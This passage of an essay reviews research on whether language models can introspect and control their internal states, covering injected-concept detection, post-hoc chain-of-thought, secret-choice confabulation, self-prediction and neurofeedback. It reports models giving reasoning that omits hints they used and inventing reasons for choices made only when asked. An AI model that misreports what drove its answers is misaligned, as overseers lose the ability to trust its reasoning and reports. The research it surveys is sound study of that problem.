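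Post-training also seems to hide some of what models can detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, on the theory that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding one trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of detection in a model's middle layers that weakened before they reached the output. Models therefore detect some injected concepts without reporting them.

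### Mistaking an odd prompt for an injection

A model may detect a disturbance without being able to identify its source. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two claims by adding trials that left the activations unaltered but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

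Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed Lindsey's version of the test, but they often classified the odd prompts as injections when the only other option was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues then let them choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama performed close to chance and tended to choose altered activations, while Qwen tended to choose no intervention.

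This is compatible with the claim that models can detect unusual internal states, since an obsessive prompt presumably produces one too. Singh and colleagues note that a system could monitor its states without knowing their origin. But a model that can't tell a peculiar request from tampering can't reliably say which of them drove its answer.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Lindsey's first three criteria. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number inside the network gets too large. The rule would be accurate and its output would depend on the internal state, but nothing in it would represent that state as altered. They think distinguishing such a rule from real self-monitoring will require evidence about how the network is organized, and they cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step.

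### Predicting one's activations from the question

In other experiments, models may have succeeded by understanding the text rather than by monitoring their activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They labelled each description according to the activations it produced in the model, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The models did well, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

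But the labels partly reflected the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues based them on an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the network's initial encoding of the words did at least as well as the models.

They found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who asked whether models could tell how strongly they held a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The models had to choose one of three levels of strength.

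| Model and belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier that saw only two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, the remembered fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, the contrary claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, the remembered fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, the contrary claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifier received "France" and "Rome" without the rest of the prompt, so its input contained no sign of a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it used simple facts such as how common a name is. Nisbett and Wilson made the same argument about their observers' guesses. Because an outsider can also succeed, the models' accuracy is no evidence of introspection, though the models may have used different clues.

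### Reasoning that supports an answer already chosen

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason, then subtracted the average for questions it later answered "no" from the average for questions it later answered "yes".

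This gave a direction that predicted the answers before the model had written any reasoning. Given one question that would get a "yes" and one that would get a "no", it ranked them correctly more than 90 per cent of the time on most tasks. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped some of the models most, the figure was 69 to 88 per cent.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along this direction, towards the wrong answer, while the model was reasoning. Its answers flipped more often than after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. In one example, the model had first reasoned correctly about the footballer Lionel Messi. After the push, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that.

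The false statement may not have been a confabulation. The push may have made the model treat Messi as a basketball player, and this mistake may have led to the answer. The reasoning would then be an accurate record of a corrupted process. But Cox and colleagues also found cases that don't fit this explanation, in which a model stated only true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. The push must have changed those answers in some way that the written reasoning left out.

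Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half its answers on the task of spotting anachronisms. A model can therefore reach an answer early and still change it after reading a bad argument placed in its own response.

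A model can also fail to mention an influence that is stated in its prompt. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. These models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

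A model that doesn't mention a hint it used presents the answer as the product of its own reasoning, and a reader will give that reasoning too much credit. But nobody asked these models what influenced them, so by Newell and Shanks's standard this is a weak test of awareness.

### Choices that didn't exist until someone asked

A language model sometimes reports a decision it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The user later asked which option the models had chosen.

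The network's activations depend only on the text so far, which was the same in every run. If the model had settled on number 7 before the question in one run, it would have done so in all of them. But the answers were spread across the ten options. The runs diverged when the program picked a token at random after the question, so a model that answered "I chose 7" was making the choice as it reported it.

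The models' answers were consistent with a choice once it was in the conversation. When the conversation stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. After a randomly picked choice had entered the conversation, their later answers agreed with it about 99 per cent of the time.

Their explanations also followed the choice. If the conversation had already supplied a reason, the models repeated it. Otherwise they produced a reason for whichever option had come up. Such an explanation is wrong about the past, because chance picked the option and the reason came afterwards.

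This argument applies only to differences between runs, so models may still settle some things in advance. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models asked to pick any food repeatedly choose the same few. Such a model has a leaning before it answers and could report it truthfully. But it can't have a hidden commitment that differs between runs if the text and the computation are the same.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

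A researcher can ask a model whether a certain change to the prompt would alter its answer, then make the change to check, instead of asking the model to explain the answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) did this with 18 models in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. Both said that adding a short misleading statement to the problem would not change their answer, but with the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini did so in all 10.

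Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about how it writes code. Asked for a function that finds the largest item in a list, it wrote an explicit loop in two of five attempts. It had predicted that an added instruction to create variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" would make no difference, but with that instruction it wrote a loop every time.

Opus 4.7's explanations suggest that it bases such predictions on how programmers normally write a function, as an outsider would. For another programming task, it put the chance that it would use one of a list of built-in functions at 92 per cent, explaining that one of them was the usual way to solve the problem. It used one in only one of five attempts.

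Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common the mistakes are. If few edits changed a model's answer, the model could score well overall by always saying that an edit would not change it. The researchers therefore measured how far each model beat a rule that always gives the most common answer, whatever the question. By that measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect.

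Training improved the scores of all three models that Zeng and colleagues tried, but most of the gain seems to come from learned prediction rather than access to their own workings. A model with such access should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Yet when the researchers trained Llama and Qwen to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction, so the evidence is mixed.

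### Models trained to report on themselves

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) got round the problem of shared common sense by giving models randomly chosen preferences, which an outsider can't guess. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, Plunkett's team trained models to weigh the features of a decision according to randomly generated weights, then asked them how much each feature mattered. A model might learn to give a lot of weight to one feature of a home and almost none to another. The models reported their weights accurately, and strong controls made it unlikely that they were inferring the weights from the question.

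This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a sensible-sounding explanation, and it resembles what Morris and colleagues found in people choosing homes. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge of their preferences rather than observing the weights they used in a particular decision.

Training can also make injections easier to report. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, whose trained models detected injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and named 71.2 per cent of concepts that were not in their training, without false alarms. This shows that a network can learn to read some of its own activations, but not that ordinary models do so.

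Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their normal workings. These models are "mixtures of experts". Many of their layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Geiping asked, for example, which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". Nobody can tell the answer from the text, but a researcher can check it exactly.

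The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a model with 32 experts in each such layer. The lookup column shows the percentage for a lookup table that always gives the most common answer for the same token and question.

| What the model had to report | Chance | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked expert | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
| The likeliest next token, leaving out the one that followed | under 0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
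| The entropy of its prediction | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| The probability it gave to the token that followed | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| The leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| The layer after which its top prediction stopped changing | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

A version trained only on the first question reached 70.5 per cent, and was right 62.5 per cent of the time even where the lookup table was wrong, so the model had learned more than which expert usually handles "cat". But it learned almost nothing about the point at which its prediction had settled, which is the closest of these questions to asking when it decided on an answer.

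It is less clear whether the model detects the route directly or infers it. The model has access to the activations that determine the route, so it could learn to calculate which expert the router would normally pick. When rounding differences decided a near-tie between two experts, the model named one of the two but could only guess which one the router had picked. Geiping also forced the router to make different choices. The model's reports stayed above chance in most versions of this test, but not when a completely random expert replaced the top one.

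That exception would be expected if the model predicts the route from its usual causes, because a randomly chosen route doesn't depend on those causes. But forcing an unusual route also disrupts the rest of the computation, possibly including the parts the model uses to report. Geiping's results therefore show that the reports depend on internal states and are more than a simple guess from the token, but they don't show that the model observes its routing directly.

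### Do models favour reasons of their own?

Language models are most reliable when reporting causes written in the conversation, such as a secret choice stated there, although reading these back isn't introspection. They can tell to some extent whether something has disturbed their activations, but are much worse at identifying what it was or where it came from. With training, they can report stable preferences and some details of their processing. They are poor at reporting influences that change an answer without looking like a reason for it, such as something misleading added to a sum or an oddly named variable. People similarly fail to report that the position of stockings on a table affected which pair they chose.

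When asked the standard injection question, post-trained models missed many injections and hardly ever reported one that hadn't happened, so their errors lean clearly towards treating outside influence as their own. This is partly a learned habit of answering no, since removing the refusal direction made Gemma report far more injections. The habit is also reasonable, because hardly anyone injects thoughts into a model in ordinary use.

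Models make the opposite error when they lack that habit or the situation is strange. Before post-training, Gemma reported a nonexistent injection in over 40% of control trials. Llama and Qwen attributed the effect of an odd prompt to tampering with their activations, correctly reporting an outside influence but misidentifying how it worked.

The evidence from written explanations is more one-sided than it looks. Cox and colleagues examined answers they had flipped themselves, and Chen and colleagues examined answers that a hint had changed. In both cases an outside influence had made the difference, so the models could miss a real influence but could not wrongly blame one. Zeng and colleagues' question allows both mistakes, because some edits change a model's answer and others don't. Counting how often models wrongly say no and how often they wrongly say yes would show whether they tend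 to under-report or over-report outside influences when no one has tampered with their activations.

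## Can a language model control its internal states, and does it claim to?

A language model's weights and the text so far fully determine its activations, so no model has control over them if control requires the freedom to compute anything else. Hume's definition of liberty requires only that a person would have acted differently if she had willed differently. A model meets a similar condition if a different instruction would have changed its activations in the way the instruction described.

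A model might change its activations because the user tells it to, or only because the prompt offers a reward for doing so. The most interesting changes are those that leave the output the same, because a model that writes about aquariums will have activations related to aquariums anyway, which shows only that it can choose a subject.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second condition, the models were told not to think about the word. In both conditions they were told to write nothing else, so the text was the same and any difference had to be in the activations.

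Lindsey measured how closely the activations, a, pointed in the same direction as the vector for the concept, v:

cosine similarity = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. If a were (3, 4) and v were (5, 0), the similarity would be 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. If v were (4, −3), it would be 0. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Lindsey used the vectors for unrelated words as a baseline.

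In every model, the concept was stronger on average with instructions to think about it than with instructions not to. It tended to spike on a few words of the sentence, with no obvious pattern. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, it faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the next word. In the Claude 3 models, it persisted to the final layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word.

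Other prompts tested whether positive or negative wording was enough to produce the difference.

| Positive and negative versions of the prompt | Difference in the concept's strength (Opus 4.1) |
|---|---|
| Think, or don't think, about aquariums | Clear |
| You will be rewarded, or punished, if you think about aquariums | Very similar |
| There is, or is no, such thing as aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
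| I often, or don't often, think about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
| You will be rewarded, or punished, if I think about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |

The second and last prompts use nearly the same words, but in the last the user does the thinking. The model's activations therefore depended on who was supposed to think about aquariums, which is hard to explain by encouraging or discouraging words alone.

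*Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports the basic effect in 14 open models, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports a weaker effect. Model size made no clear difference across the 14 models, so the researchers suspected a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks certain words as worth attending to while the model copies. A model could do this without monitoring its own state, and Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not require introspection.

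*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* tested finer kinds of control in 25 models. Most could represent a concept more strongly or weakly when asked to think about it at a given intensity out of 4. Models could also concentrate it at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, although this ability varied widely. None could confine it to a particular layer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models tested, had the best overall score, and according to the post's summary, the newest model scored lowest in five of seven families. The researchers doubt that newer models have less control, and suspect that these models "think" in some form the test doesn't detect.

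### Telling a model not to think of something

Lindsey found that a forbidden concept often stayed above the baseline. This recalls Wegner's students and their white bear, but the prompt has to name the concept to forbid it, and naming it leaves a trace. The closest equivalent to the human effect would be a concept that became stronger when forbidden than when merely mentioned. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did not consistently find this. Mentioned concepts were the easiest to recover from the activations, forbidden ones somewhat harder, and absent ones much harder. Forbidding a concept occasionally had a stronger effect than mentioning it, but only in some individual parts of the network.

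The 25-model comparison suggests better suppression, since most models reduced the forbidden concept to about its level in trials that didn't forbid it, though almost never below that. One reader of the post objected that a model might still represent something like "avoid bread" in a different direction from "bread", which the measurement would miss. A low score therefore shows only that the usual pattern for "bread" is weak.

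Wegner's students reported their thoughts, but nobody could independently check those reports. Lindsey could check the model's activations but didn't ask the model whether it had managed to follow the instruction, so the machine experiment lacks the self-reports that the human one had.

### Learning to move a score

A prompt like "think about aquariums" names the state that the model has to produce. The model would need more control to reach a state that nobody has described, using only feedback about how close it has come. In a technique called neurofeedback, people can learn to do this with their own brain activity.

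In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback for language models. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where its activations fell along a chosen direction. In the labelling task, which Singh and colleagues later criticized, the model saw labelled examples and had to predict a label. In the control tasks, it also saw labelled examples but had to imitate one of the labels. The model wrote its own sentence in "explicit" control, while in "implicit" control the researchers gave it a randomly chosen one.

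Models shifted their activations towards the requested label in both versions, but much less when they couldn't choose the words. They did best with directions that had a clear meaning, such as the difference between moral and immoral behaviour, or that accounted for a lot of the variation in their activations.

A model that writes a kind sentence will have activations typical of kind sentences, so success in the explicit version may only show that the model controls what it writes, as Singh and colleagues also argue. Supplying the sentence doesn't fully solve this problem, because the examples still show the model what sort of sentence to write. Lindsey points out that the model's activations may then reflect the sentence it was preparing before the researchers overwrote it. Lindsey's own experiment is open to a similar objection, though its prompts told the model not to write about the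 concept.

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed the examples. They had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score out of 100, which was the only feedback they received. In some sessions, the score rose as the model's activations became more typical of, say, a positive sentence, and in others it rose as they became less typical. A model that controlled its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the two kinds of session. On the sentiment task, the activations drifted towards "positive" in both, and also when the scores were random.

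Beyond this drift, the two kinds of session differed significantly at the end, in the expected direction, in 45 of 120 comparisons. Half of the comparisons concerned the activations, and the rest whether the model called the sentence positive, morally acceptable or true. The effects were small and varied between models and tasks, so Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control.

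*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's control of its own activations from its skill at the feedback task. One model wrote sentences, which were scored using either its own activations or those of another model reading them. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, but they moved other models' scores by similar amounts. They had evidently learned which sentences scored well, which a model can do equally well when the activations are another model's.

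Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence and prefilled it at every turn, so the model wrote nothing. They compared real scores with random ones under instructions to raise or lower the score:

control = (real − random, when raising) − (real − random, when lowering)

If the score ended 1 point above the random session when the model was supposed to raise it, and 0.8 points below when it was supposed to lower it, the result would be 1 − (−0.8) = 1.8. If real feedback raised the score by 1 point under both instructions, the result would be 0.

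| Model | Control after 30 turns, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 |
| Seven other models | Within 0.2 of zero |

On this scale, 98 per cent of ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points, so even the largest effect is tiny. The researchers also can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently under the two instructions. Still, the two Qwen effects appeared within a few turns and persisted, and word choice can't explain them. When the score came from a detector for deception and similar concepts, no model learned to lower it.

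So models can easily strengthen a concept that the prompt names, but can barely reach an unnamed state by trial and error. Similarly, a person might be able to picture an aquarium on request but not slow her heartbeat by watching a monitor.

### What developers train models to say

A model's description of itself may be largely unrelated to these abilities, because the two can develop at different stages of training. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* found that the OLMo models' overall control score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in next-word training to about 0.38 at its end. The score then stayed roughly level through post-training, when a model acquires its usual ways of talking about itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to do introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals performed better.

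*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) compared how 115 models describe themselves in 4,595 conversations. DeTure first asked each model which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then responded to that prompt and answered a survey about what the activity had been like. On average, models denied having preferences in 11.4 per cent of the opening answers, and 18 per cent of the survey answers contained a denial, but the rates varied widely.

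| Model or family | Denial in the first answer | Denial in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama models | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 models | 82–95% | 82–95% |

Models from the same developer tended to give similar answers, and DeTure concludes that developers train the denials in. That is plausible, since it would be odd if every Qwen 3.5 model lacked preferences and every Llama model had them. But DeTure didn't compare the same model before and after post-training, so other things that a developer's models share could also explain the similarity. OLMo-2, which denied having preferences or experiences in more than 80 per cent of conversations, would be a good candidate for that comparison if its intermediate versions can hold a conversation.

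DeTure goes further and calls the denials misrepresentation, because a model that says it has no preferences will still choose a theme for a story. Whether that is misrepresentation depends on what "preference" means. A model can favour some themes, in the sense of producing them more often, and still be right that it doesn't enjoy them. The survey's introduction cited recent research on introspection in language models, which may have influenced the answers. DeTure, who wrote the paper with Claude's help, accepts that the study measures whether a model's statements are coherent, not whether they are true.

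### Why "I chose this" and "I have no preferences" are equally weak evidence

A statement is evidence for what it asserts only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false:

strength of evidence = P(statement | true) / P(statement | false)

Suppose post-training leads a model to say "I have no preferences" 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it has any. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so hearing the statement shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the model has preferences. The same applies if another developer trains its model to say "I chose this because I liked it" 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it did. Either statement could be true, but hearing it isn't evidence either way.

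A model's reports about its internal states can still be informative after training if the rewarded answer depends on the state. Geiping rewarded models for correctly naming the expert that had processed a word, so the correct answer changed with the internal state. If a developer rewards the same answer whatever the state, even a modest-sounding denial of control is no more trustworthy than a claim of control.

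Whether a model is right to say "I chose this" also depends on what counts as choosing. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that picking outputs at random according to learned probabilities is neither choice nor authorship, and that models don't produce their outputs for reasons or own them as commitments. On this view, a model over-attributes choice to itself whenever it says "I chose this". That seems right about the random draw, as in the secret choices that Shkolnikov's models made only when someone asked. It is less clear for the probabilities, which depend on the instructions and can heavily favour one answer before any draw, as they did when G. and Lindsey's models picked a food.

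### Comparing claimed with measured control

No published study appears to have compared how much control a model claims over its activations with how much it has. Aoki and colleagues came close by tracking a model's answers alongside its activations, but they asked whether the sentence was positive or negative, not whether the model had changed anything. In DeTure's survey, models rated their activity from automatic to intentional, but there was no internal measurement to compare with the ratings.

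Researchers could fill this gap by extending Lindsey's experiment:

1. Ask the model to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and record its activations.
2. On half the trials, chosen at random, remove the aquarium direction from the activations while the model writes. On the other half, remove an unrelated direction, so that both halves involve a disturbance.
3. Check that the concept was strong in the second kind of trial and absent in the first.
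4. Ask the model whether it managed to think about aquariums as it wrote.

The conversation would read the same in successful and blocked trials, so a model that relied only on the text, or on a trained habit, would give the same answers in both. H would be the share of successful trials in which the model claims success, and F would be the share of blocked trials in which it does. Three imaginary models show how the results might look.

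| | Over-attribution (F) | Under-attribution (1 − H) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims control | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always denies control | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Usually reports correctly | 10% | 10% | 2.56 |

The researchers would have to remove the concept from every layer in which it appears, because later layers could otherwise rebuild it from the instruction. They should also record the activations before they question the model, because *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that asking a model to rate an internal state can displace that state.

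In a simpler test, without interference, researchers could ask a model to think about aquariums only at the end of the sentence, which many models can do, or only in the twentieth layer, which none of the 25 tested models could do. A model that claimed success at both would be overestimating its control, and one that denied both would often be underestimating it. But a model could pass because it had learned in training that layers are hard to control, so only the version with identical conversations could show that its answer depended on what had happened inside it.
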